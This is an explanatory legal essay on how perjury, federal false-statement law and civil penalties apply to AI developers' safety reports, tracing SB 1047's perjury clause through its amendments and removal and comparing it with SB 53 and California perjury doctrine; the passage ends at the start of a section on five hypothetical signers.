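# Perjury and False-Statement Penalties in AI Safety Legislation

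## How the law punishes a false safety report

Perjury and false-statement laws punish people who lie to public bodies. They matter to AI policy because legislators have begun to require AI companies to report on the dangers of their own models, and those reports have little value if companies can falsify them without penalty. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

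Regulators learn most of what they know about a new model from the company that built it, which runs the tests before release and keeps the results. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. A year earlier, an analysis for the California Assembly quoted an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. Outside evaluators would reduce regulators' dependence on developers but not end it. Under a federal bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic, registered evaluators would review each developer, but developers would still run their own tests and write their own reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic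 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The argument about perjury began with an earlier California bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). It would have applied to "covered models", AI models that took a very large amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. The bill would also have made developers certify safety matters under penalty of perjury, but an amendment removed that clause in August 2024.

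### Three kinds of penalty

Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false statement about a material matter, either under oath or in a declaration made under penalty of perjury. Such a declaration is a signed written statement that the law treats like sworn testimony, although nobody administers an oath. Congress added these declarations to the general federal perjury statute, 18 U.S. Code § 1621, in 1976. An officer who signs a safety report "under penalty of perjury" is therefore in roughly the same legal position as a witness in court.

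A false-statement offense is the crime of knowingly lying to a public body, even without an oath or declaration. The main federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies to matters within federal jurisdiction, so it would usually not cover a report sent only to a California office.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on civil penalties, which are fines the government recovers in a civil suit, with no criminal conviction or prison. The law prohibits frontier developers, the companies that train models above a set amount of computing power, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its penalty section, *§ 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

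| | Federal perjury (§ 1621) | Federal false-statement offense (§ 1001) | Civil penalty (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | California's Attorney General, and nobody else |
| Oath or declaration | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not, the ordinary civil standard |
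| Maximum punishment | Five years in prison and a fine | Five years in prison (eight in terrorism cases) and a fine | $1 million per violation |

State perjury laws follow the same pattern as the federal one, and state prosecutors bring the cases. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) lists the maximum criminal fine for a § 1001 violation as $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. SB 53's penalty section does not specify a standard of proof, so the table gives the one that civil courts ordinarily use.

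A jury in a criminal case has to be close to certain that the officer lied, while a jury in a civil case only has to find the violation more likely than not. Perjury can be even harder to prove. Under § 1621, an old common-law rule requires the government to use two independent witnesses, or one witness and corroborating evidence, to prove that sworn testimony was false. In a case about a safety test, the laboratory's logs could presumably corroborate the witness.

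The penalties also fall on different parties. Courts have convicted corporations under § 1001, but the Congressional Research Service finds that prosecutions over false signed declarations appear to involve only individuals. SB 53's fine falls on the company. A perjury clause thus puts the risk on whoever signs, and an engineer or compliance officer is likely to view that risk very differently from a fine of less than 0.2 percent of the employer's annual revenue.

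### What the signer knew

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gives useful help. The company then sends the regulator a report, signed by an officer, stating that the model did not.

The report is false in each of the following versions of the story, and the legal result depends on the officer's state of mind when signing it.

An honest mistake is not a crime, for example when an analyst swaps two columns in a spreadsheet and the officer checks the figures in the usual way and believes them. The Supreme Court has described perjury as false testimony that a witness gives with willful intent, "rather than as a result of confusion, mistake, or faulty memory", and § 1001 doesn't cover mistakes or accidents either. SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances",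 so the company should avoid the civil penalty too.

*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Here the officer believed the figures but never opened the test report, whose first page gave the true result. This is not a crime, because the officer believed the statement was true. SB 53's civil penalty reaches further here than either of the federal crimes. The law's exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, and this officer had only good faith, so on a plain reading the company could owe a penalty for an honest statement that nobody checked.

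*Recklessness* means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk that the statement is false, as when an officer signs a report after a colleague has warned that the figures look wrong and that a rerun is under way. The law is less clear on whether this counts as knowing that the statement is false. An archived manual page, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, allows reckless disregard for the truth to count as knowledge, particularly where the person consciously avoids learning the facts. The Congressional Research Service cites an appeals court for a similar rule: consciously disregarding a likely falsehood, or looking away from it, "amounts in law to the same thing" as knowing. An officer who tells the colleague not to send the rerun would very probably meet this standard. The outcome is less certain for one who merely takes a chance, and would depend heavily on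 how strong the warning was. For perjury under § 1621, prosecutors have to show that the signer did not believe the statement.

*Knowledge* is the simple case, in which the officer has read the true result and signs a report stating the opposite. If the report is a declaration under penalty of perjury, this is the conduct perjury law exists to punish, and SB 53's exception does not protect the company.

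*Willfulness* also concerns the officer's purpose and, in federal false-statement law, can concern what the officer knew about the law. An officer might know the result is false but think the report is public relations with no legal force. On the Justice Department's archived page, "willfully" means little more than deliberately and with knowledge, so this officer would be guilty. The department later changed its position. *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions*, by the lawyers Athey, Farhat and Melzer, explains that prosecutors using § 1001 now have to prove that the defendant knew the false statement was unlawful. The officer might then have a defense, if a jury believed that the officer didn't know this.

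The meaning of "willfully" in the perjury statute is less settled. The Congressional Research Service finds little authority on it, and courts have variously described it as deliberate falsification, intent to deceive and acting intentionally. The uncertainty probably matters less in practice, because a person who signs directly beneath the words "under penalty of perjury" can hardly claim to have thought that lying was lawful. Putting that warning on the same page as the false statement may be the most useful thing a perjury clause does for a prosecutor.

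If the officer learns a week later that the model passed, the earlier signature does not become perjury. Staying silent afterwards can be a federal crime of concealment, but only if some law requires the officer to disclose. An officer who lies and confesses a week later has still committed a crime, because neither § 1621 nor § 1001 has a defense for taking back a lie, although a very quick correction may weaken the proof of intent or materiality.

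### Materiality and literal truth

A false statement also has to be material, or capable of influencing the decision of the body that receives it. The bioweapons result plainly meets this test if the regulator can do anything about a dangerous model. SB 53 also requires developers to publish which languages a model supports, but a mistake about that is almost certainly not material.

A false statement can be material even if it did not deceive the regulator. The test is whether the statement could influence the regulator, so the officer's false report would still be material if a whistleblower had already sent in the true result.

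The materiality test is harder to apply when no decision is pending. Under SB 53, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments on their own websites, and no office has to approve the model first. A defense lawyer could reasonably ask which decision the false result was capable of influencing. Federal courts have faced a similar problem in grand jury investigations and pretrial depositions. The Congressional Research Service observes that the usual definition of materiality is difficult to apply there because the inquiry is still open-ended. SB 53 uses the word "materially" without defining it, so California's courts may have to decide how the test applies to these summaries.

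A literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to deceive. The Supreme Court held this in *Bronston v. United States*, when it reversed the perjury conviction of a witness at a bankruptcy hearing. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he answered that his company had once had one, which was true but concealed that he had had one himself. Similarly, if a model failed a bioweapons test in March and passed it in May after further training, an officer who wrote only that "the model failed the test in March" would not commit perjury under federal law. SB 53 covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it would probably cover this omission.

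### Lying about a model and building a dangerous one

All of these rules punish a statement rather than the harm that a company's model does. Two more versions of the example show the difference.

An officer who knowingly signs a false safety report under penalty of perjury has committed the crime even if the company then locks the model away for good and it harms nobody. If the company instead truthfully reports that the model passed the test and releases it, nobody has committed perjury, even if someone uses the model to make a weapon. The company could still face lawsuits by victims and liability under any duties of care that a safety law imposes.

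The California Legislature's digest of one version of SB 1047 lists an expansion of the crime of perjury and, separately, a civil penalty that the Attorney General would recover for violations. Public arguments about the bill often conflated the two. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, organized a letter claiming that under the bill developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) came closer to the text. Its *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warns of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state agency, but leaves out the requirement that the person know the statement to be false.

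Wiener replied to both firms in July 2024. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and neither are harms that result from a model or wrong predictions about its performance. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion, noting that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to state willfully that information is true while knowing it to be false. The startups' letter was therefore wrong on this point.

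He was less exact about the other half of the bill. He wrote in his letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the version before the August amendments also allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. SB 1047 therefore exposed developers to somewhat more liability for unsafe conduct than he had suggested, but that liability was civil.

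The startups had one better reason to worry. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes a clause in SB 1047 that would have required developers to state under penalty of perjury, before training a model, whether it would reasonably have hazardous capabilities. The officer in the running example reports a test that has already happened, but an officer under SB 1047 would have been signing something closer to a forecast. If the forecast turned out wrong, people looking for someone to blame could mistake it for a lie.

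Some legislators want to imprison people for the AI they build, even if they never lie to regulators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it remains in committee. It would prohibit the development of AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that certain company decision-makers who recklessly violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, four times the maximum for federal perjury.

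## SB 1047's perjury clause, from introduction to removal

The words "under penalty of perjury" appeared in SB 1047 from the day Wiener introduced it until August 2024. In February they applied to one document, which a developer would file before training a model. By mid-April they applied to three documents, and by July to two, both about models already in use. Legislators amended the bill ten times, so an accurate description of the clause from March could be wrong by June.

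Every version before August required developers to send these documents to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created. Its staff would have reviewed the annual certifications, published summaries of their findings, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged developers a filing fee. The final text dropped the Division and required developers to send the documents to the Attorney General instead.

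| Version | What the developer filed | When | Signer named in the text | Penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Its basis for concluding that a model would lack hazardous capabilities | Before training | None | Yes |
| 7 February | A certification of compliance, with test results, for a model that it cleared only after training | Within 30 days of release | None | No |
| 7 February | A certification of compliance for any model that it had not cleared | Every year | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | No |
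| 16 April | The same three documents, but clearing a model before training became optional | As before | As before | Yes, for all three |
| 3 July | A certification of compliance for a newly released model | Within 30 days of release | None | Yes |
| 3 July | A certification of compliance | Every year that the model stayed in use | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Yes |
| Final text | A statement of compliance for a new model | Within 30 days of release, or of first use for anything beyond training and testing | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | No |
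| Final text | A statement of compliance | Every year that the model stayed in use | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | No |

### February: a certification before training

As Wiener introduced it, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether the model qualified for a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a safety margin and considering changes that people might make to the model after training.

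The bill defined a hazardous capability as a model's ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. It listed mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and comparable threats to public safety.

A developer that reached a positive determination had to send the Division "a certification under penalty of perjury that specifies the basis for that conclusion". The bill allowed this determination if the new model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than a model for which a developer had already made such a determination. Because the new model did not exist yet, the developer would have certified an expected score.

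The determination excused the developer from most of the bill's safety duties. Without it, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the means to shut it down, write and follow a safety and security protocol, and certify its compliance every year. A false determination could have exempted a dangerous model from those duties, which is probably why the drafters applied the perjury penalty only to this document.

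Bloomberg Law described the clause a little too broadly, saying that developers in general would make this statement. Every developer had to consider before training whether its model might be hazardous, but only a developer that decided it was not had to certify anything at that stage. A developer that was unsure could take on the safety duties instead and sign nothing under penalty of perjury.

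The February text was inconsistent about whether perjury applied to the annual certification. Neither the operative section on that certification nor the section on the certification that followed testing mentions perjury. But the digest, which legislative counsel writes, describes the annual certification and then immediately adds that the bill would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury". Anyone who read only the digest would have thought that the chief technology officer could be prosecuted for perjury over a false annual certification.

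The bill treated careless determinations separately from dishonest ones. A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that ignored a foreseeable risk or a weakness in testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standard-setting bodies, had identified it by the time of release. A careless developer would lose the exemption and have to meet all the duties it had skipped, and it might face a civil penalty for skipping them.

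The bill's text of 8 April also has a rule for good-faith errors, which the introduced text lacked. A developer that had honestly misjudged its model would count as complying with the rules on determinations if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The rule did not mention perjury, and an honest error could not have been perjury anyway, so its value was as protection from the Attorney General's civil suits. It did little for a developer that discovered its mistake months after release, because the reporting deadline would have passed.

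### April to June: the clause spreads, then loses its first target

The most important change to the clause before its removal came on 16 April. That day's version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "shall" with "may", so that a developer could skip the determination, and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It also added "under penalty of perjury" to the certification after testing and to the annual certification.

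These edits made the clause harder to avoid. Under the February text, a company could avoid it by not claiming that its model was harmless. Under the April text, every developer of a covered model would have had to make a declaration under penalty of perjury, either certifying its reasons for claiming the exemption or certifying its compliance every year. A specified type of executive had to sign the annual declaration. The April edits may have been partly a correction, since they brought the operative text into line with what the digest had implied since February.

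In the annual certification, the officer also had to describe the nature and magnitude of the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, report the outcome of testing, and assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. The Division could require other useful information.

When the Senate passed the bill, Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* warned that the Division would have wide scope to define "perjury" charges against developers for the misconduct of their users. The bill let the Division decide the format of the certification and some of its contents, but not redefine perjury, and no version attached perjury to what users did. The phrase about the "rigor and detail" of a safety protocol, which the newsletter cited in support, comes from a list of factors for the Division to consider when drafting model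 jury instructions. In the April text, those instructions were for actions over violations of the bill's safety section, whereas a prosecutor would bring a perjury charge under the state's Penal Code.

The same newsletter reported that the state was preparing for "increased incarceration costs". This probably reflects a standard provision in California bills. The state constitution requires the legislature to reimburse local agencies for costs it imposes on them, except those that arise because a bill creates or expands a crime. SB 1047 invoked that exception, so its text had to state that it expanded the crime of perjury, but this was not a forecast of how many executives would go to prison.

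In the California Legislature's 5 June text, the certification became easier to sign honestly. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, a developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. The bill now specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers still had to make the pre-training certification under penalty of perjury. The amendments also limited covered models to those costing more than $100 million in computing power, which excluded small companies from the clause unless they spent that much.

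The exemption was removed two weeks later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists its elimination first among the committee's proposed amendments. Without the exemption, developers had nothing to certify before training, so the clause lost the part that most resembled a forecast, but the annual certification remained. The analysis also records that Wiener had committed to further work with the committee on the bill's enforcement provisions, so these were already open to negotiation two months before he dropped the perjury clause.

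### What remained in July

The California Legislature's text of 3 July is the last version with the clause. It required the developer to submit "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section" each year, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer, for as long as the model or a version of it under the developer's control stayed in commercial or public use. A separate certification, also under penalty of perjury, was due within 30 days of a model's release, but the text did not specify who should sign it.

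By July the bill also required the annual certification to explain how the signing officer had checked the company's compliance. The officer had to list the materials reviewed, describe the testing done to support the certification, and give contact details for any third parties whose work the company relied on. From 2028 the certification would also have to include the latest report by an outside auditor. These details made the certification more useful to a prosecutor, because an officer's opinion of a model's dangers is hard to prove false, but the company's own records could show whether the officer had reviewed a particular red-team report.

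The certification still required some judgment about the future, because the officer was certifying compliance with the whole section. The section required a safety protocol that, if followed, gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every version of the bill used "critical harm" as its term for the disasters it listed.

For violations from 2026 onward, the July text also let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a developer that failed to comply with any requirement of the safety section, whether or not the model caused harm. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million to come under the bill, so the maximum for a first violation would have exceeded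 $10 million. The requirement of actual harm or imminent risk applied only to court orders to modify, shut down or delete the model. An officer who lied could therefore have faced prosecution for perjury, and the company a large fine, even if the model had hurt nobody.

### The August amendments

Wiener's amendments of 15 August changed both of these penalties. The sponsors' summary of the amendments is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions of the bill on 19 and 22 August.

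Calvin writes, under the heading "Elimination of penalty of perjury", that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability". Certifications of compliance became statements of compliance, submitted to the Attorney General instead of the Division. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, took over updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors from the Division, but not publishing summaries of developers' certifications.

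Calvin writes that Wiener made the amendments to address concerns he had heard from people in industry, academia and the open-source community. The overview gives more specific reasons for several changes. Startups and larger companies had objected to a rule on uniform pricing, other stakeholders worried about the cost of a new bureaucracy, and others feared that the state would enforce the law too early. The overview gives no specific reason for changing the perjury clause and doesn't identify anyone who had asked for the change.

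The most likely cause of the removal is the campaign by a16z and the startups whose letter Y Combinator organized, both of which had complained loudly about jail. The August overview does not mention Anthropic, so it is not evidence that the company, which had written to Wiener in July asking for its own amendments, wanted this one. Wiener had defended the clause in July, saying that it punished only deliberate lies. The overview does not retract that defense, and the removal looks more like a concession to an argument that was reducing support for the bill than an admission that the critics had read the clause correctly.

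The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the most common standard in negligence law, so courts already know how to apply it. The final bill lists factors for courts to consider, such as the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

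Under reasonable assurance, the signing officer vouched partly that the protocol would keep the company from producing an unreasonably dangerous model. After the switch to reasonable care, the officer vouched for the company's conduct, which is much easier to know about. Another August amendment similarly required developers to record their tests and results before release, instead of specifying the tests before training. Brookings judged that the switch to reasonable care would probably reduce safety rigor and increase legal certainty.

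The change of standard therefore addressed part of the objection to the perjury clause in the same week that Wiener removed the clause. If he had kept the clause alongside the new standard, the officer would mostly have been certifying what the company had done and what its tests had shown.

The final bill, as enrolled by the California Legislature, is otherwise worded much like the July version. A developer must "annually submit to the Attorney General a statement of compliance", signed by the same senior officer. The officer still has to explain how he or she verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the testing performed. The July certification had to give "the nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might cause, while the final statement has to give "an assessment of" their nature and magnitude, a small edit that makes the passage more clearly an opinion.

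### The penalty for a false but harmless statement

Before the August amendments, a person who lied risked prosecution for perjury. The amendments removed that risk and kept fines of up to 30 percent of a model's computing cost, but they also restricted those fines, so civil penalties did not replace perjury for false statements that led to no harm.

An officer might sign a statement of compliance declaring that she has reviewed the year's test reports and that the company has followed its protocol, when she has not opened the reports and the company has skipped the protocol's annual review. Under the bill's July text, she could have faced a perjury charge even if the model turned out to be safe. The company could have been fined for skipping the review, regardless of what she had signed.

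Under the final text, the large fine applies only to a violation that causes death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that constitutes "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Neither the skipped review nor the false statement does any of these. Calvin's overview states that developers would face civil penalties only for violations causing harm or imminent risk. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, reads the bill the same way, describing the 10 percent fine as the penalty for a "first post-harm violation".

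The bill kept some fines that did not require harm, but none of them fits this case. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists fines of $50,000 per violation for cloud providers that broke the rules on identifying their customers, developers that violated the whistleblower protections, and auditors who knowingly broke the auditing rules or lied in their reports. But the enrolled text ties that figure to violations of the customer rules and leaves the amount for an auditor's first offense unclear. It caps fines for related violations at $10 million.

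The bill's treatment of auditors is hard to reconcile with its treatment of developers. It prohibited outside auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations, and the Attorney General could seek a fine even if no one was harmed. It had no equivalent prohibition for the chief technology officer's statement of compliance. If the officer and the auditor had told the same lie about a safe model, only the auditor would have risked a fine under the bill.

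One clause prohibited developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their safety protocols, but only "in a manner that violates" another state law, so it added little to what was already illegal. The clause was among the whistleblower provisions, where the automatic fines applied to violations of the Labor Code. A false report to the Attorney General would not ordinarily violate that code.

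Under the final text, the Attorney General could still have brought a civil action for any violation. Several remedies did not require harm, including injunctions, declarations, damages, attorney's fees and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A court could have ordered the company to carry out the missing review and file a correct statement. Damages would have been worth little in a case with no victim. The Attorney General might have asked for a fine under the general words about other relief, but a judge would probably have refused to use them to award a penalty that a more specific paragraph does not allow in such a case, so the company might have paid only the state's attorney's fees.

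The result is different if the model is dangerous. Suppose the company from the earlier example released the model that had given useful help with a biological weapon, and its officer reported that the model had not. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was itself a violation, and the Attorney General could have argued that it was also an imminent threat to public safety. The fine would then have been for the release, with the false statement as evidence that the company knew about the danger. The final bill could therefore punish lies that concealed a potential disaster reasonably well, but only if someone outside the company found out in time. It was poorly suited to punishing lies about whether the company was doing its safety work at all, which the annual statement was best placed to deter.

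### Existing law on false filings

Calvin's overview points instead to existing law as the deterrent to lying. It states that the new statements conform with "existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", but doesn't name a statute. The enrolled bill left any such law in place, because its duties added to those under other laws and its enforcement section did not limit them.

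The closest fit is section 115 of the California Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged instrument for filing in a public office. Like perjury, the offense requires knowledge of the falsehood, but it does not require an oath or a declaration, so an unsworn statement of compliance could in principle fall under it. The officer who lied about reading the test reports might then have faced a felony charge even after the August amendments removed the perjury clause.

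The doubt is over the word "instrument", which most naturally describes a deed, a lien or another document that creates or transfers legal rights. A defense lawyer would argue that a company's report on its own safety work is not an instrument. California courts have sometimes applied the section more widely, but a statement of compliance about an AI model would have been a new case. A prosecutor would have had to win this argument before addressing whether the officer lied, whereas a declaration under penalty of perjury would have avoided it. Federal false-statement law would usually not have helped the prosecutor either.

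The sponsors were right that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, and the section-by-section summary is also correct that the earlier bill's only criminal penalty was for "intentionally lying on a business statement". Neither point means that lying to the Attorney General would have been lawful. The August amendments removed the clearest way to prosecute such a lie, along with the company's fine for a violation that harmed no one. SB 53 later restored such a fine for false statements by large developers.

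### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day. FastDemocracy records votes of 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September.

His veto message objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention perjury, which had been removed from the bill six weeks earlier, or criticize the civil penalties. His closest remark was that the consequences for bad actors should be severe, clear and enforceable.

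## What a prosecutor would have had to prove in California

SB 1047 made false certifications punishable as perjury but did not define the crime, so a prosecutor would have relied on sections 118 to 126 of the California Penal Code. Like the federal statute, *Penal Code section 118*, as published on Public.law, covers both lies under oath and lies in a certification made "under penalty of perjury", as long as state law permits the certification. SB 1047 would have permitted it.

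Section 2015.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure sets the general rules for these unsworn declarations. The signer must state that the contents are true under penalty of perjury, and must sign and date the document. The document must also either give a place of signing in California or state that the declaration is made under California law. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* shows that section 118 also applies to statements signed outside the state, so the second option matters for a company whose executives work elsewhere. The Frontier Model Division could have printed the required wording on its form.

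### The elements

The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), lists six elements of perjury when the false statement is in a signed certificate. The prosecutor must prove all of them beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Element | What the prosecutor must prove | Likely evidence for an SB 1047 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The defendant certified something under penalty of perjury, and the law permitted this | The signed form |
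| Known falsehood | The defendant willfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false | Test records, and proof that the officer had seen them |
| Materiality | The information was material | The form's purpose, and what officials used it for |
| Awareness of the penalty | The defendant knew the statement was under penalty of perjury | The words printed above the signature |
| Intent | The defendant intended to certify falsely | Deleted results, edited drafts, messages to colleagues |
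| Delivery | The defendant signed the certificate and gave it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true | The filing itself |

The form would have established most of these elements. A false certification that was never delivered would not be perjury, but nobody would have disputed delivery once the Division had the document. The disputes would have been over materiality and the officer's state of mind.

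In California, information is usually material if it would probably have influenced the outcome of a proceeding, so this definition fits an annual filing as badly as the federal test does. The California Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *People v. Hedgecock* (1990). Roger Hedgecock, a former mayor of San Diego, had signed financial disclosure forms under penalty of perjury and left out large amounts of support from two friends. The court held that an omission from such a form is material if a reasonable person would very likely consider it important in judging whether a candidate deserved office or whether an official could act without bias. The court based this test on the purposes of the disclosure law.

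A court hearing an SB 1047 case would probably have used that bill's purposes in the same way, and asked whether a reasonable official would think the misstatement important in judging the model's danger or the company's compliance. In the mayor's case, the court also rejected the Attorney General's argument that leaving out anything the law requires is automatically material, and gave a misspelled donor name as an example of a trivial error. SB 1047's July text required contact details for outside parties whose work the company had relied on. By this reasoning, an officer who knowingly gave an out-of-date phone number would not have committed perjury.

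The jury decides whether a statement is material. Hedgecock's twelve perjury convictions were overturned because the trial judge had told the jurors that his statements were material. Prosecutors do not have to show that the signer knew the information was material.

California has its own version of the federal two-witness rule. Under section 118(b), a statement cannot be proved false solely by the contradicting testimony of one person other than the defendant, but the additional evidence can be indirect. The July bill required safety protocols detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, so the state could in principle have rerun a disputed test. On a plain reading, section 118(b) applies only to falsity, so a jury might be able to find from a single colleague's testimony that the officer knew the statement was false.

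Perjury carries a term of two, three or four years. Section 126, as printed in Justia's *2007 California Penal Code Chapter 5. Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury* (2007), sets those terms in state prison, but a 2011 sentencing reform moved most of them to county jail. A judge can also grant probation. Hedgecock was sentenced to three years' probation, including one year in county jail, for conspiracy and twelve counts of perjury. Prosecutors sometimes add the separate felony of offering a false instrument for filing. The defendant in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Feinberg* (1997) was appealing convictions for both crimes over a mechanic's lien, a claim that an unpaid builder records against a property.

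### Section 125 and the honest signer

Like the startups' letter, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warns that developers could be charged with perjury for failing to foresee a misuse. It gives an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, in which an attacker uses a chatbot to write a convincing email to the staff of a wastewater plant. The developer in that example has not knowingly certified anything false.

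Critics of the clause could have made a better argument from section 125 of the Penal Code, which, in FindLaw's current text, makes "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" equivalent to a known falsehood. Hardly anyone can claim to know that a large AI model is harmless, so an honest officer who signs an unqualified statement about a model's safety might seem to commit perjury. The Chamber of Progress does not mention section 125, and neither does Brookings, whose defense of the clause relies on the requirement that the signer know the statement is false.

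A trial judge once read section 125 this way, in a case that the California Supreme Court decided in 1898, *People v. Von Tiedeman*. At an earlier trial for trying to record a forged deed, the defendant had testified that a woman posing as the landowner tricked him. Asked whether a photograph showed the same woman, he answered "Certainly." Prosecutors said that it showed someone else and charged him with perjury. The judge at the perjury trial told the jurors that nobody can know a thing that is not so, and that a positive statement that turned out to be false was therefore perjury.

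The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the instruction would have let a jury convict a man who was honestly mistaken. It held that section 125 does not define a separate crime and must be read with the word "willfully" in section 118. To commit perjury, the speaker must make the statement "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true" and must intend others to take it as fact. The court also quoted legal treatises under which careless belief is not perjury, even if a little diligence would have exposed the error. A century later, in *People v. Hagen* (1998), a case about false tax returns, the court relied on this ruling to show that "willfully" in perjury law means more than doing something on purpose.

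A later decision, the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Bass* (1959), is harsher. A man on trial for possessing narcotics had testified that a doctor gave him a prescription, but the doctor had never met him. He argued that he had been drunk at the time and had relied on what was written on the prescription form. The court upheld his perjury conviction, adding that at the very least he had spoken "rashly and recklessly about a matter which he did not know to be true", which might well be perjury.

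That remark is weak authority for convicting an officer who was merely careless, although taken alone it could support doing so. The judges had already concluded that Bass was determined to deceive the court, and they distinguished him from people who make honest mistakes. An intermediate court also cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The two decisions are consistent if section 125 covers people who know they are guessing.

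The Judicial Council of California's modern jury instruction includes an optional paragraph on section 125, which judges give if a party asks for it and the evidence supports it. The paragraph equates lying with an unqualified statement by someone who "does not know whether the information is true". Unlike the 1898 ruling, it does not require that the speaker be conscious of not knowing. Under another paragraph, which judges always give, a defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Jurors would have to apply both paragraphs, and a defense lawyer would spend much of the closing argument on the second.

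That leaves an officer who has studied the results and thinks the statement is very likely, though not certainly, true. Neither decision deals with partial confidence, since Von Tiedeman claimed to recognize a woman he had met and Bass had no honest basis for his story. The 1898 court described the target of section 125 as a witness who knows "that he does not know anything about the matter". An officer who has weighed real evidence and reached a conclusion is not such a witness and would probably be safe. A small risk remains, although the phrase "good faith mistakes are not perjury" suggests there is none.

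A signer can remove most of the risk under section 125 by qualifying the statement. The required assessment of whether the safety protocol might fall short already gave signers a place to express doubt. But the certification of compliance was a flat statement, and the Division controlled its format. A one-sentence form with no room for reservations would have made section 125 considerably more dangerous to honest signers.

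### Five signers

Suppose five officers each sign the July version's annual certification for a model their company has tested to see whether it can help with biological weapons.

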